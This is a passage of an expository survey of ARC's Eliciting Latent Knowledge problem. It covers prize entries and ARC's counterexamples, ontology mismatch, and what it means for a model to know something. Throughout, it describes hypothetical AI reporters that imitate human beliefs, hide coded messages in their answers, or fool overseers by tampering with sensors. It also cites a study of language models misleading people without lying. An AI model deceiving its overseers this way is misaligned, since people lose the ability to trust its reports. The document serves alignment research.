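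Rewarding a reporter for helping a second AI is meant to rule out random answers of this kind. In most versions, the second AI tries to guess the predictor's activations. In others, it predicts future observations, or tries to tamper with sensors or defend them. The second AI should have limited computing power, because with more it might recover the predictor's activations even from answers that look random. The 16 listed winners include Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, whose proposal drew on human concepts.

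Entrants could stop a reporter from hiding information in its wording by removing everything except the meaning, or by asking only questions with a few possible answers. They could also require the answers to be consistent with each other. But people can't check every fact, so the reporter could still make some up, for example to encode a message in claims about the far side of the moon. Developers can leave out irrelevant questions, but if tampering is possible, there are also many relevant facts that people can't determine from the footage, including whether any tampering has occurred.

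A second group of honorable mentions tried to detect a human simulator by looking for a model of a person inside the reporter. For example, developers could train another model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's activations and penalise the reporter if the predictions were accurate. The breaker answers that a program can do the same job in a scrambled form that is hard to adapt to another purpose. An extreme version of this scrambling is known in cryptography as indistinguishability obfuscation.

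One reader objected that this kind of scrambling takes an extraordinary amount of computation. In 2017, scrambling a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true took 23.5 minutes and produced 11.6 gigabytes of output. The reply from ARC's side was that scrambling multiplies the computation by a factor that doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two reporters. If scrambling made the invented simulator a trillion times slower, it would take 10²¹ steps, but the direct translator would still be slower if the predictor had more than 10²⁰ nodes. ARC also thought that much simpler scrambling would defeat the actual proposals. When the reporters are compared by computation, the breaker can therefore ignore any fixed slowdown, however unrealistic the predictor needed to offset it.

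The proposals to restrict activations aim to let the reporter read enough to find the truth but not enough to predict what people will believe. If the reporter chooses which activations to read, this can fail because predicting the belief may take fewer of them than finding the truth. Fixing the choice in advance helps only if the predictor stores each kind of fact in a consistent place. But it might store a list of statements in its own internal language, where a fact's position depends on what the predictor detected first. Some entrants instead proposed giving many reporters different random selections of activations. If finding the truth takes many more activations than predicting the belief, almost any selection large enough to reveal the truth will also be enough to predict the belief.

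In the compression family, a separate model compresses the predictor's state into a smaller state, Z, which should be enough to answer a set of questions S but not to reconstruct the footage. The builder hopes that the easiest way to do this is to keep the honest answers. In the shortest possible code, however, an outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If a person who sees the footage would be 99% sure that the diamond is safe, a code built around that person's beliefs needs about 0.01 bits to record that it is safe and about 6.6 bits to record a theft.

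The best compressor may therefore compute what people would believe and encode only that, which reproduces their mistakes. But finding such a code may be impractical, since the simplest method goes through every possible world. ARC counted the existence of an approximation that takes little compute as a further pessimistic assumption. It expected a real compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others, so this counterexample is weaker evidence against the strategy than its simple form suggests.

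Abram Demski's proposal tests whether the reporter's answers correspond to causes inside the predictor. The test starts with a question and an answer different from the reporter's, such as "the diamond is outside the vault". It looks for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer, then reruns everything in the predictor that depends on the change. A person then asks the reporter more questions and judges whether the new answers make sense together.

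This is easiest if each answer depends on a small, fixed part of the predictor, so that one can change the part about the diamond and leave the rest alone. Otherwise, a bad reporter can check one part of the predictor for interference and treat a change there as a coded instruction, such as "answer as if the diamond were outside". It then imitates what a person would say in that case. The search selects the coded change because it is smaller than a realistic change to the whole state, and the reporter's answers will be consistent.

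Proposals to train a sequence of reporters start with a predictor simple enough that honest translation is the easiest way to answer questions. Developers then train a series of slightly better predictors M₁, M₂, …, each with its own reporter R₁, R₂, …, and penalise differences between consecutive reporters. At each step, updating an honest reporter should be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. ARC compared this to the common hope among machine learning researchers that a system honest early in training will stay honest.

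The trouble comes when a predictor starts using a second method of prediction. In the Game of Life, it might begin by tracking individual cells and later add a model of gliders, the small patterns that travel across the grid. Its predictions could still change gradually, for example

prediction = 0.99 × old method + 0.01 × new method

But the reporter can't add 1% of a translation. Suppose, for illustration, that translating the new method takes 10,000 bits and simulating a person takes 1,000. The honest reporter needs all 10,000 bits as soon as the new method appears, so training may use the human simulator for that part. The resulting reporter would probably be honest about what the old method represents and unreliable about the rest.

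A builder could reply that the predictor might need its own translator between cells and gliders, which the reporter could use. ARC thought the breaker could easily suppose that the predictor would do better if it used the translator's bits to improve the new method.

In the final family of prize entries, the predictor gets help from an AI that reasons in the human's model. The reporter describes the situation in human terms, the helper draws conclusions, and the reporter translates them back for the predictor to use. An honest description could save the predictor some work, but a human simulator has already done the helper's reasoning to produce its description, so it gains nothing from the help.

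But a false description could save more computation. The reporter might invent a computer in the corner of the room that runs a calculation the predictor needs and whose output determines what happens next. The helper would then spend its time on that calculation. People could read everything the reporter told the helper and still learn almost nothing about the real room.

Several smaller groups of entries had similar problems. Hiding parts of the input doesn't help if the human simulator can guess what people saw. Rewarding answers that help a person predict the footage can favour the simulator, because it describes a world that behaves as the person expects. Asking many reporters to agree can also favour simulators if most of the reporters are simulators.

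Training in realistic simulations provides correct labels automatically, but there may not be enough such simulations to produce a competitive predictor. If developers use a learned simulator, they have to elicit that simulator's latent knowledge.

### Why so many entries agreed

The convergence that the Alignment Research Center remarked on is clearest in the family of strategies based on usefulness to another AI. The center's results list 29 names or teams by strategy, 16 of them in this family.

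There may be few basic ideas for solving the problem. The largest family of proposals isn't among the report's five penalties, so its entrants weren't just varying one of them. Taylor and colleagues had also discussed an idea like the continuity proposal before the report came out.

The contest rules pushed entrants towards using the model's structure. The Alignment Research Center told them that better data probably wouldn't be enough and that they would need to "open up the black box" by adding a term to the loss that depends on that structure. It held proposals that penalised only behaviour to a higher standard, although it suggested that using an AI to help compute the loss might work. That hint fits the largest family of entries well. The Center also advised entrants not to worry about predictors more complicated than inference in an unknown model of the world.

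Karnofsky presented the contest as a game set in a "contrived hypothetical situation", so entrants who wanted to win had little reason to question that situation. ARC recommended the problem as a way to understand its research and "get into ARC's headspace". If the exercise worked, the entries should share some assumptions.

ARC's way of sorting the entries may also have made them look more alike. One entrant proposed a model that reconstructs the predictor's internal state z from a question Q and an answer A. To answer a question, the system would choose the A with the highest value of

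P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A)

Here P(A | Q) is how likely the answer is before looking at the predictor, and P(z | Q, A) is how likely the observed state is if that answer is right. ARC had grouped this entry with the proposals that reward usefulness, which fail when reporters hide information. The entrant argued that hiding information would only make this model worse at predicting z. After some discussion, ARC's side replied that the judges might have misunderstood the entry, and that it seemed more promising than the versions that hidden information could defeat. The replacement counterexample resembled the one against the downstream penalty, and ARC's side hadn't yet formalized it.

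The framing seems to explain why most of the families attach a reporter to a fixed predictor and then look for a better reward. Whether it also explains the choice of reward is less clear. The Alignment Research Center reported that the largest first-round award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, the only person listed under continuity, so at least one entrant found an unusual strategy within the same rules. Giving the problem to people who hadn't read the report would be a better test of the framing's influence, but the contest didn't do this.

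In the comments on the results, Mark Xu wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but hadn't revealed any fundamental obstacle. He put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three. A reader replied that ARC's standard excluded the most promising directions. Several reporters will usually fit the same data, so choosing between them has to depend on something about the model's structure, and the reader thought no solution of that kind could work for every possible predictor.

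## Whether the AI's concepts can be translated into human ones

An ontology mismatch is a difference between the concepts an AI uses to predict the world and the concepts people use to understand it. Christiano and colleagues treat ontology identification, the task of matching the two sets of concepts, as a special case of ELK. In this case, the predictor only does inference in a probabilistic model, and the main difficulty is matching its concepts to human ones.

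Earlier researchers wanted to give an AI a goal defined in human terms, and asked what that goal would mean if the AI described the world in other terms. They often discussed edge cases and plans that push the world into unfamiliar states. ARC wanted only good answers to plain questions, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera.

### Three kinds of mismatch

The standard examples come from physics. People may think in terms of rigid bodies while the AI models atoms, or use the standard model of particle physics while the AI models vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find such examples useful but don't think they are very likely. They also suspect that such gaps would be comparatively easy to close. Ordinary science might find the deeper theory more efficiently than gradient descent, and a suitable penalty might then pick out the translation.

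An AI could also work at a higher level than people do. It might use unfamiliar principles about how ideas and societies behave to make long-range predictions, without representing any individual's beliefs or wishes. It should still be good at predicting what individuals say, so training might produce the human simulator instead of a translator.

They worry most by far about a messy mismatch that can't be described as a difference of level. An AI might mix its rules of thumb for thinking with its beliefs about particular things, or it might reason from a tangle of correlations that has no hierarchy. As evidence, they point out that people who look inside large language models recognise some of the structures, but many others remain obscure. These models may think mostly in human concepts that nobody has located yet. Or some of their thinking may be alien, with no short explanation, and may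 get harder to follow as the models improve. The authors consider both plausible.

A full solution to ontology identification would still leave part of ELK unsolved. A predictor might train a smaller model, for example to simulate the objects in a room more quickly, and that model would have latent knowledge too. The reporter would need a new translation each time this happened. Christiano and colleagues called such difficulties learned optimization. They were very uncertain whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of ELK's remaining difficulty.

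### Five premises

The direct translator depends on five premises:

1. A Bayes net is an adequate model of how people think.
2. Every human concept that matters is some function of the predictor's state.
3. Among the functions that fit people's answers, one is correct.
4. People could recognise the correct function if they saw it.
5. Training can find this function without changing the predictor.

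Christiano and colleagues don't set these out as a list, and they are much less sure of some than of others.

### Human thought as a Bayes net

In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement, one reader called the human Bayes net "a crucial premise of the report" and said the authors had defended the simplification for AIs but not for people. The criticism was largely fair. The main text assumes that people use Bayes nets. In a footnote, the authors concede that people don't, but say only that a more realistic model should give the same picture.

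Cotra defended the premise by appealing to the worst-case standard. Mark Xu gave the more practical reason that ARC had a good sense of what a solution should look like for Bayes nets, and he offered to restate any argument that seemed to depend on them. The reader agreed that starting with simple assumptions was useful, but was still a little wary of how much the report says about concepts in people's Bayes nets.

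In one of the report's borderline cases, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, the bad air that people once thought spread disease. The overseers' net has a node for miasma, and new observations make miasma more or less likely. But someone who learns about viruses may drop the idea of miasma altogether, and inference in a fixed net can't represent that step. Christiano and colleagues treat it as a switch to a different net.

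Picturing people as Bayes nets matters more for the builder than for the breaker, who can use a person with a fixed net as the test case. A builder may want to use human abilities that the net leaves out, such as running experiments or judging whether a whole set of answers is plausible. ARC's rules allow this, but a builder who pictures people this way may not think of it.

### Whether the functions exist

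The report's Game of Life appendix describes a world where translation functions clearly exist for at least some concepts. The predictor assigns a probability to every possible history of the cells, while people count the live cells in each block and explain those counts with a short list of objects.

| Object | Live cells | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Stays still |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth |
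| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally |
| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column |
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still |

Object D is a glider. To find the probability that there is a glider at place l at time t, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain one:

P(glider at l at time t) = Σ P(h), over all histories h with the glider's cells at l at time t

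If something else produced the same counts, the human simulator would report a glider and the direct translator wouldn't. The translator has to look for sixteen patterns, because a glider passes through four shapes in each of the four directions it can travel, but anyone can write out all sixteen and check them.

"Active" is harder to translate because people in this world use the word for anything that changes in a way they can't explain, so no list of patterns corresponds to it. One of the sample questions in the appendix is whether a certain cell is Active. A translator that counted as Active whatever people would call Active after watching the grid would be working the way the human simulator does. Concepts that people use when they are confused may correspond to nothing in the predictor's terms except that confusion.

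Outside such toy worlds, the reason to expect the functions to exist is that both models make good predictions. Christiano and colleagues suppose that each model corresponds in some real way to the world, and that direct translation goes from the predictor's model to reality and then from reality to the human's model. This works if the parts of each model match parts of the world. But the predictor as a whole could be accurate even if few of its parts match anything people could name.

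If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the functions are much more likely to exist. According to the hypothesis, certain summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that many kinds of minds and machines will converge on them. A predictor that works well would then probably have something like our concept of a diamond.

In February 2022, Wentworth described what this would mean for the SmartVault. Treat the frames of the video as random variables X₁, …, Xₙ, and look for a summary F of all of them that makes most of them roughly independent:

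P(X₁, …, Xₙ | F) ≈ P(X₁ | F) × … × P(Xₙ | F)

Frames that show the same diamond are correlated. A tiny flaw visible in one is likely to appear in others, so F has to record it. If the vault's AI then covers the camera with a screen showing a simulated diamond without the flaw, the early frames no longer help predict that detail in the later ones, and F has to record two diamonds instead of one.

A perfect simulation would leave no such trace in the frames. Wentworth also didn't yet know how to separate F into parts, because the calculation gives a single summary that mixes the diamond, the wall and the lighting together. The hypothesis is also about what most systems will learn, so even if it is true, it can't meet a standard that a single strange predictor would defeat.

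*Natural Abstractions*, a later distillation and critique of Wentworth's work, distinguishes the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular kind of redundant information describes them. A direct translator needs only the first claim to be true, but Wentworth's method for finding the diamond needs both. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the first claim.

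The prize entry by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar proposed in its title to "route understanding through the human ontology". It is one of the entries that reward usefulness to another AI. The strategy works only if human concepts can express enough of what the predictor knows. A predictor that knows about viruses but has to explain everything in terms of miasma could convey that the guests at a party will fall ill together, but probably not which drug would help them.

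### Whether one function is correct

In *REPL's and ELK* (2022), Scott Viteri described translation as a map F from states of the machine's model to states of the human's. If U_H measures how good people think each state of their own model is, the machine can evaluate one of its own states s with

U_M(s) = U_H(F(s))

This evaluation is only as good as F, and Viteri went on to ask what properties F needs.

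One reader of the Alignment Research Center's announcement built on a comment by Viteri and suggested matching states by their predictions. A machine state and a human state would be close if they led to similar expectations about future observations, whatever actions followed. Someone playing the breaker replied with a state in which the AI has connected the camera to a box that simulates the human's model. The camera shows exactly what the human's model predicts for a safe diamond, so this machine state is at distance zero from the human state in which the diamond is safe.

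The reader thought a planner would have little reason to build such a box, and that something in the real world might disrupt it, so the predictions wouldn't match exactly. The breaker answered that keeping a diamond safe gets harder as thieves become more sophisticated, while fooling the camera stays about as hard as before. The reader pointed out that another AI might guard the box so well that the chance of disruption became negligible, and then the two states would match. So agreement about every future observation isn't enough to identify the correct function.

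Christiano and colleagues look for the difference in the causes of what people see. Their borderline cases include a chair that people regard as a single lasting object but an AI represents as constantly changing fields.

| What happened | Question | Answer the authors want |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual happened to the chair | Is it the same chair as a minute ago? | Yes |
| Someone swapped it for an identical-looking chair at 7:05 | Does it look the same because nothing has happened to it? | No |
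| Someone replaced it piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06 | Does it look the same because nothing has happened to it? | No |
| Ten guests at a party caught a virus | Was miasma present? | Yes |
| Someone poisoned ten guests at a party | Was miasma present? | No |

It is debatable whether a chair replaced piece by piece is still the same chair. But it looks the same because someone chose the new pieces to match the old ones, which is not why chairs usually look the same. The answer about miasma is meant to depend on whatever normally makes people at the same party fall ill together. That is a virus, so "miasma" refers to the virus even though the theory of bad air is false. Poison produces the same pattern only by coincidence. The authors would never count a case about miasma as a serious counterexample, because the human concept is too vague to make the right answer clear.

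In a comment on the announcement, Charlie Steiner objected that human judgments depend on the details of how people model the world. Anyone who assumes that "the same diamond" is simply a fact about the diamond will run into problems, especially if a search selects for cases where those details matter.

Another example in the report supports Steiner. Tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when Alice asks for a random number, and "Paris" when she asks for the capital of France. According to the report, "randomness" would be an acceptable explanation for "7", but it would be clearly wrong to say that Bob answered "Paris" because he learned it at school. The machines interfere both times, but the judgments differ because people have an explanation for how someone knows a capital and none for why someone picks a particular number. So which function is correct depends partly on what people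 already believe.

Ramana Kumar raised a related doubt about Xu's claim that whether the vault contains the diamond is unambiguous, even though people may be unable to tell from any set of observations. Kumar suspected that a question is ambiguous if no possible observation could settle it. The reply was that one can construct toy universes in which the answer is clear but nothing a person could do would reveal it. In the Game of Life, for example, the rules and the cells determine whether there is a glider, however little the people in that world can see.

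ARC sets unclear cases aside, which is reasonable for finding counterexamples but would be risky in a finished system, because a search might settle on one of them. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" partly answers this concern by arguing that if the world is going well, nobody should have to wonder whether people are alive and healthy, so a plan that makes the question hard to answer has already gone wrong.

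### Whether people could recognise it

Christiano and colleagues compare the predictor's model to a computer program that aliens use to simulate our universe. Humanity might need tens of thousands of years to work out the program's rules. But if the aliens handed over the code and a way to turn it into video, people could watch themselves walking around in the simulation and look for the parts of the code responsible. Once they found the true correspondence, their understanding might "click into place", perhaps after only a few years.

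For example, suppose people propose that a certain pattern of cells in the Game of Life could be object D. They already believe that D moves diagonally and that Active regions emit it on about 2% of steps, so they can run the cells and check both. A wrong pattern would probably fail one of the tests. But the human simulator would pass because it gets its answers from those same beliefs.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" mentions this difficulty when it compares ELK with interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. If a single neuron represents the diamond, researchers can find it and check how it relates to other neurons. But if a human concept is a very complicated function of the network, a reporter can easily make up the structure that researchers hope to find.

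What they need is a way to tell a discovered correspondence from an invented one. One idea in the report is to ask why a reporter's answers agree with what people expect. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor and the people are reasoning about the same reality and that the reporter matches the right parts of their models. If e is the explanation for the agreement, then

odds of H given e = prior odds of H × P(e | H) / P(e | a random reporter)

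As an invented example, suppose the prior odds in favour of H are one to a billion, and the explanation is a trillion times as likely if H is true as if it is false. The odds in favour of H then become a thousand to one. The human simulator is consistent because it searches for answers people would find consistent. Once people know this, its consistency is hardly evidence of correct translation.

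Christiano and colleagues said they were probably more excited about this approach than any other, but they couldn't yet define what counts as an explanation. They also weren't satisfied with hoping people would recognize the right correspondence when they saw it. They wanted a procedure that a team could follow for any Bayes net, at least given enough time.

### Whether training can leave the predictor alone

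The formal statement of ELK doesn't include this premise, since it lets developers change how they train the predictor. Most strategies adopt the premise anyway to stay competitive.

In the comments on the announcement, someone on ARC's side wrote that they were open to training the predictor differently to make it easier to interpret. But they were very wary of changing its regularization, because neurons that respond to several unrelated things may work better.

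Quintin Pope, another commenter, thought that interpretable models could remain competitive. His example was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. He cited a paper that separated dropout's benefits and reproduced them by adding a term to the loss and noise to the training updates. Pope also argued that the human brain performs very well and seems easier to interpret than current networks, since otherwise it should be nearly impossible to reward an animal by stimulating its brain. The dropout result shows that developers can sometimes replace one form of regularization with another with little loss in performance, but it isn't evidence about whether concepts familiar to people are also the most efficient.

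A developer who leaves the predictor unchanged also has to accept whatever it calculates. Wentworth noted that once a screen covers the camera, an efficient predictor may stop calculating what is behind it, because it needs only the picture on the screen. Its calculations would then not show whether the diamond is still there. Wentworth thought one might still find out by using the predictor's knowledge of how objects move to continue the simulation. In that case, it is unclear whether the predictor already knew the answer.

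### An argument that automatic identification is impossible

Flint, Shimi and Miles (2022) tried to show in *Implications of automated ontology identification* that no automatic method could do all this safely. Their argument has seven steps:

1. Choose a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and a set of easy cases that people always answer correctly. In the SmartVault, these might be the plans that use only one actuator.
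2. Suppose that an automatic method takes people's answers to the easy cases, along with a predictor that calculates something relevant, and produces a reporter. The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.
3. Since every new "yes" is correct, add those cases to the easy set.
4. Train another predictor, apply the method again and keep all the reporters. The combined system answers "yes" whenever one of them does, so it never says "yes" wrongly either.
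5. If a suitable predictor can always be found, the process has no place to stop until the system answers every case correctly, however strange.
6. In very strange cases, the right way to extend a concept depends on what people want it for.
7. The training answers contained no information about what people want. The system has apparently got this information from nowhere, so the method can't exist.

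The example given for step 6 is a paragliding event whose organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could sensibly extend their categories in several ways, and they chose between them according to their goals.

Flint and colleagues said that they hadn't found a formal proof of impossibility, and that either half of the argument might be mistaken. One gap is that the process may never produce a system that answers every case. In another of their examples, a reporter has to decide whether Hungarian essays are about astrology. A reader imagined an easy set of only short essays, with each round adding essays that have one more blank space at the end. Every round would make progress, but the process would never reach a long essay without the extra spaces. Flint and colleagues agreed that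 they might need a stronger guarantee, such as solving a fixed share of the remaining cases each round. If that share were 10%, about 0.5% of the cases would remain after fifty rounds.

Step 5 also assumes that a suitable predictor will always turn up. The method in step 2 is guaranteed to work only when someone supplies such a predictor, so one can accept the method and still doubt that there will always be another. Another reader thought this assumption was the main reason for the surprising result. The authors replied to similar doubts that a method with no guarantee of going beyond the easy cases would be trivial, since it could just memorise them. That is a good reason to require some progress beyond the easy cases, but it doesn't justify assuming that progress can continue forever.

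Several readers objected that iteration can't create information. Flint and colleagues agreed, and said they meant to show that a method with both guarantees would make an absurd process possible, not to recommend that process. They added that if people's easy answers contained enough information to settle the hard cases, the rounds would just be a slow way of extracting it.

The requirement that "yes" is never wrong matters a great deal here. One reader described 20 on/off actuators with about a million possible settings, half of them safe. If the reporter makes one mistake in every 1,024 additions, its chance of labelling all the safe settings correctly is less than 10⁻²²². The authors accepted that they would probably need to weaken the guarantee, and suggested combining reporters that use different sensors. Another reader replied that the reporters' mistakes might not be independent.

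The guarantee may also be impossible for a reason unrelated to human values. Suppose two possible worlds agree on all the easy cases and on everything else the method can see, but disagree about one hard case. A reporter that must never wrongly say "yes" has to say "no" about that case in both worlds. The authors objected that this reasoning would also show that a computer can't learn to tell cats from dogs. But a cat classifier has no absolute guarantee. It works because pictures of animals are regular enough to make good guesses possible, and a reporter might work the same way. It is uncertain whether concepts are regular enough for this, and there is much less evidence about them than about pictures.

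The most damaging objection is that the set of cases changes during the argument. It starts with only cases where the question has a clear answer, but by step 6 it includes cases where people would have to decide what their words should mean. If those cases are excluded, the system can answer every remaining case without information about what anyone wants. A reader added that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" when the concept no longer applies, and that a planner could avoid such situations. Given these objections and the gaps in step 5, the argument doesn't establish its conclusion.

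Flint and colleagues' best reply is that a system can't know when to stop without understanding people's values. Suppose a robot surgeon turns someone's dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy but starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. If the vault's AI did the same to the diamond, the owner wouldn't mind. Moving or rotating the dog or the diamond is harmless, so they asked how a reporter could learn that mirroring is dangerous for dogs but not for diamonds.

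The replaced chair suggests that the reporter may not need to learn this. The dog still looks like itself, but only because something has rebuilt every part of it to match. A reporter that could recognise this would raise an alarm without knowing anything about food or what owners want for their dogs. It would raise the same alarm about the diamond, so the owner might reject a safe plan. The authors thought it reasonable to treat every mirror image as going too far, but they didn't see how a reporter would learn that rule on its own. They also warned that developers who ruled out all very sophisticated plans would lose ground to less careful competitors.

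## What it means for the model to know something

When the reporter tells the owner that a stolen diamond is still in the vault, the training strategy has failed only if the model knew better. In the formal problem statement, a model asked a question Q must not give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer A′. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks because they have no formal definition of it and don't really expect one until the problem is solved. Until then, they rely on human judgment and a list of informal criteria.

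### The seven criteria

A breaker who wants to show that the model knew A′ was the better answer should describe a case with these features:

1. Q is plainly about something in the real world, Z, both in this case and in the relevant training examples.
2. A and A′ are very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, the gap between them is large compared with the uncertainty about it.
3. Z has observable effects that people roughly understand.
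4. The AI understands how people use the relevant words. It would answer Q correctly where people can work out Z for themselves, if doing so lowered its loss.
5. Z matters to the training task, so changing Z would greatly change how well different outputs score.
6. Some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks Z, and the AI does better at its task because of this.
7. That feature is also helping in the case at hand. Because of it, the AI's output has a much lower loss in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would have if A were right.

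Christiano and colleagues treat a case that clearly has all seven features as compelling evidence against a strategy, though a builder can still argue that the model in that case didn't really know. They don't say that knowledge requires all seven.

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that sparkles slightly differently, and the people watching don't notice. Whether the real diamond is on the pedestal is a yes-or-no question, and people understand roughly how a diamond shows up on camera. The AI can talk about diamonds and correctly reports thefts that people can see. It also predicts the fake's sparkle, which would be the wrong prediction if the real diamond were still there. It could do this only if something in its calculations registered the swap. So the model knew, and a reporter that answers that the diamond is safe has failed.

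A perfect fake is harder to judge. The footage would be the same if the real diamond were in place, so the seventh feature is missing for the question about the diamond. It may still be present for a question about tampering, since the camera would have shown an empty pedestal without the fake. The list isn't enough to decide whether the model knows where the diamond is.

The strawberry on a plate is a poor test of the reporter because nobody has decided which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries. If an AI is asked to make a strawberry from scratch, and the reporter is then asked whether the result is really a strawberry, neither answer would be a clear failure.

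But the owner can ask the reporter where the object came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed of another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. An object built atom by atom has no such history. The reporter might say that the atoms came together by chance, or that something happened that people wouldn't understand. The owner could tell from either answer that this isn't an ordinary strawberry, without anyone having to define "strawberry".

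### Narrow elicitation

Under narrow elicitation, the reporter only has to answer questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. It doesn't have to settle what words mean or teach people new concepts. Important things may still happen that nobody knows how to ask about.

The reporter must distinguish an ordinary history from an abnormal one. Suppose the cameras show people who look safe and happy. In the ordinary history, the AI met their needs, they went on living normal lives, and working sensors recorded them. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, the people might be actors or machines, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. In each case, the scene looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way. The reporter has to reveal that the ordinary story is false, but it doesn't have to explain what happened instead.

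Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that this is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want until later.

They sketch how an AI's goal could be based on this idea. A person today, H₀, compares the possible future people in the AI's predictions and chooses one to trust, H₁. This might be H₀ tomorrow if the AI locks the door, rather than H₀ tomorrow if it doesn't. H₀ can use narrow questions to find out whether each of them ate, slept and stayed healthy. H₁ then chooses H₂, and so on:

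H₀ → H₁ → H₂ → … → H_limit

The AI picks the action that the last person in the chain would like best. H₀ never has to judge the distant future, such as whether some alien form of life has moral value. Nobody can consult H₁, who lives in a predicted future, so the AI has to predict what H₁ would choose. The real world also isn't deterministic, so each person would have to choose among probability distributions over future people. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* presents the scheme only as an illustration.

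ARC's more immediate plan requires less than this. According to an answer in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* (2022), ARC hopes to train AI systems based on how much people like the actions the systems propose. ELK would supply people with the key facts about an action's consequences when the model understands something they don't.

### Representing, believing, lying and being right

Short accounts of ELK often describe it as making an AI tell the truth or catching it in a lie. Karnofsky described it the first way when he announced the contest, and *ELK shaving* reads the report the second way. Both descriptions conflate things that can differ.

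A model represents a fact if its internal state carries information about that fact. It believes the fact if its calculations treat the fact as true. A predictor that predicts the camera will fool the owner might represent both the theft and the owner's opinion that the diamond is safe, but it believes only that the diamond is gone. A speaker lies by saying something it believes is false. An answer is true if it matches the world, whatever the speaker believes.

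Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between honesty and truth with a football referee who relies on linesmen. The linesmen are right 99% of the time, but in this case they wrongly report that a player is offside. The referee passes on their call, which is honest but false. Another referee has perfect linesmen but thinks they have taken bribes, so he ignores their correct report and makes a call that is also honest but wrong.

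In their definition, an answer y about a variable Y is honest if no other value seems more probable to the agent, given what it observes:

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations), for every possible value ŷ

The probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. This definition can be too weak for the vault example. If the predictor gives a 60% chance that the diamond is safe and a 40% chance that the thief has it, the honest answer under this definition is that the diamond is safe, but an owner choosing between plans would also want to know about the 40% chance of theft.

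Here are four possible answers to the question of whether the diamond is still in the vault.

| Situation | Predictor's belief | Answer | True? | A lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, with a direct translator | Gone | No | Yes | No |
| Theft, with a human simulator | Gone | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Theft that fools the predictor, with a direct translator | Safe | Yes | No | No |
| No theft, but the AI expects one and tries to hide it | Gone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

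A solution to ELK has to prevent the second case. It allows the third, since the predictor doesn't know about the theft. In the last case, the answer is true only by luck.

Deceiving someone doesn't require lying either. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open-source language models and found that some could reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

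### What the reporter wants

The human simulator's answer isn't necessarily a lie, because the simulator may not know what the predictor knows. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a May 2022 post by Skade, challenges the idea that the difficulty lies in what the reporter wants. Skade used to think that a human simulator wants to look good to people and a direct translator wants to answer honestly.

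The post starts with an AI that has no predictor. Its developers train it on questions that people can answer, with perfect labels. Skade thinks it would more likely learn to work out the answers than to predict what people think, because predicting people would be an extra step. It would still fail on much harder questions, since nothing in its training taught it how to answer them. A human simulator works out its own answers instead of reading them from the predictor, so it also lacks the ability to answer hard questions, whatever its goal.

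The best objection, which appears in the post itself, is that the predictor may already contain a forecast of what people will think, and this forecast may be easier to translate than the true state of the vault. A reporter could then rely entirely on the predictor and still give the same wrong answers a person would. A wrong answer isn't excused because the reporter itself lacks the information, since the seven criteria apply to the whole model, including the predictor.

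### Whether the target is truth or belief

In November 2022, a forum writer using the name c.trout argued that a reporter should aim to report what the predictor believes about the vault, even when the predictor is wrong. Aiming for the truth instead would require developers to build something that finds out what really happens in the vault, which c.trout compared to automating science.

Training a translator on people's answers has a different problem: in logic, the same sentences can be true under many interpretations. A translator could match the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs, as long as the sentences in the training data were still true. More data would rule out many such interpretations, but not a translator that works out what a person would say and then looks for an interpretation that makes it true. c.trout suggested training the reporter to imitate experts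 who study the inner workings of networks, while following how each of the predictor's concepts develops during training. The reporter would copy any systematic mistakes the experts made.

Even a perfect account of the predictor's beliefs might leave out something important. c.trout imagined people in 1763 guarding a lump of jade in a vault, unaware that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A plan turns their jadeite into nephrite, and the reporter says, honestly and correctly, that the jade is still in the vault. But if jadeite is the mineral they would have cared about, they have lost it. c.trout wanted the reporter to warn people when an answer leaves out details they have no words for.

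This example challenges the claim that narrow elicitation is enough, because the question seems clear to the people asking it. One reply is that they could use the method for the strawberry and ask whether the lump looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The answer would be no, but they would have to think of asking.

Friedl and colleagues provide the best reply to the claim that truth is a distraction. If an agent is rewarded for each true answer, its best strategy is to give the answer it thinks most likely, which is the honest one. They also prove, under certain conditions, that a sufficiently capable agent's best guesses are always correct if its observations contain enough information. Honest and truthful behaviour are then the same, so rewarding truth is a reasonable way to get honesty. But the evaluators have to know the truth, and the proof assumes that the agent and the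 developers use the same variables, so it doesn't resolve c.trout's worry about diamonds and eggs.

### When the predictor stops keeping track

In *Is ELK enough?* (February 2022), Adam Shimi questioned whether a direct translator would always give the diamond's location. The post presents joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles.

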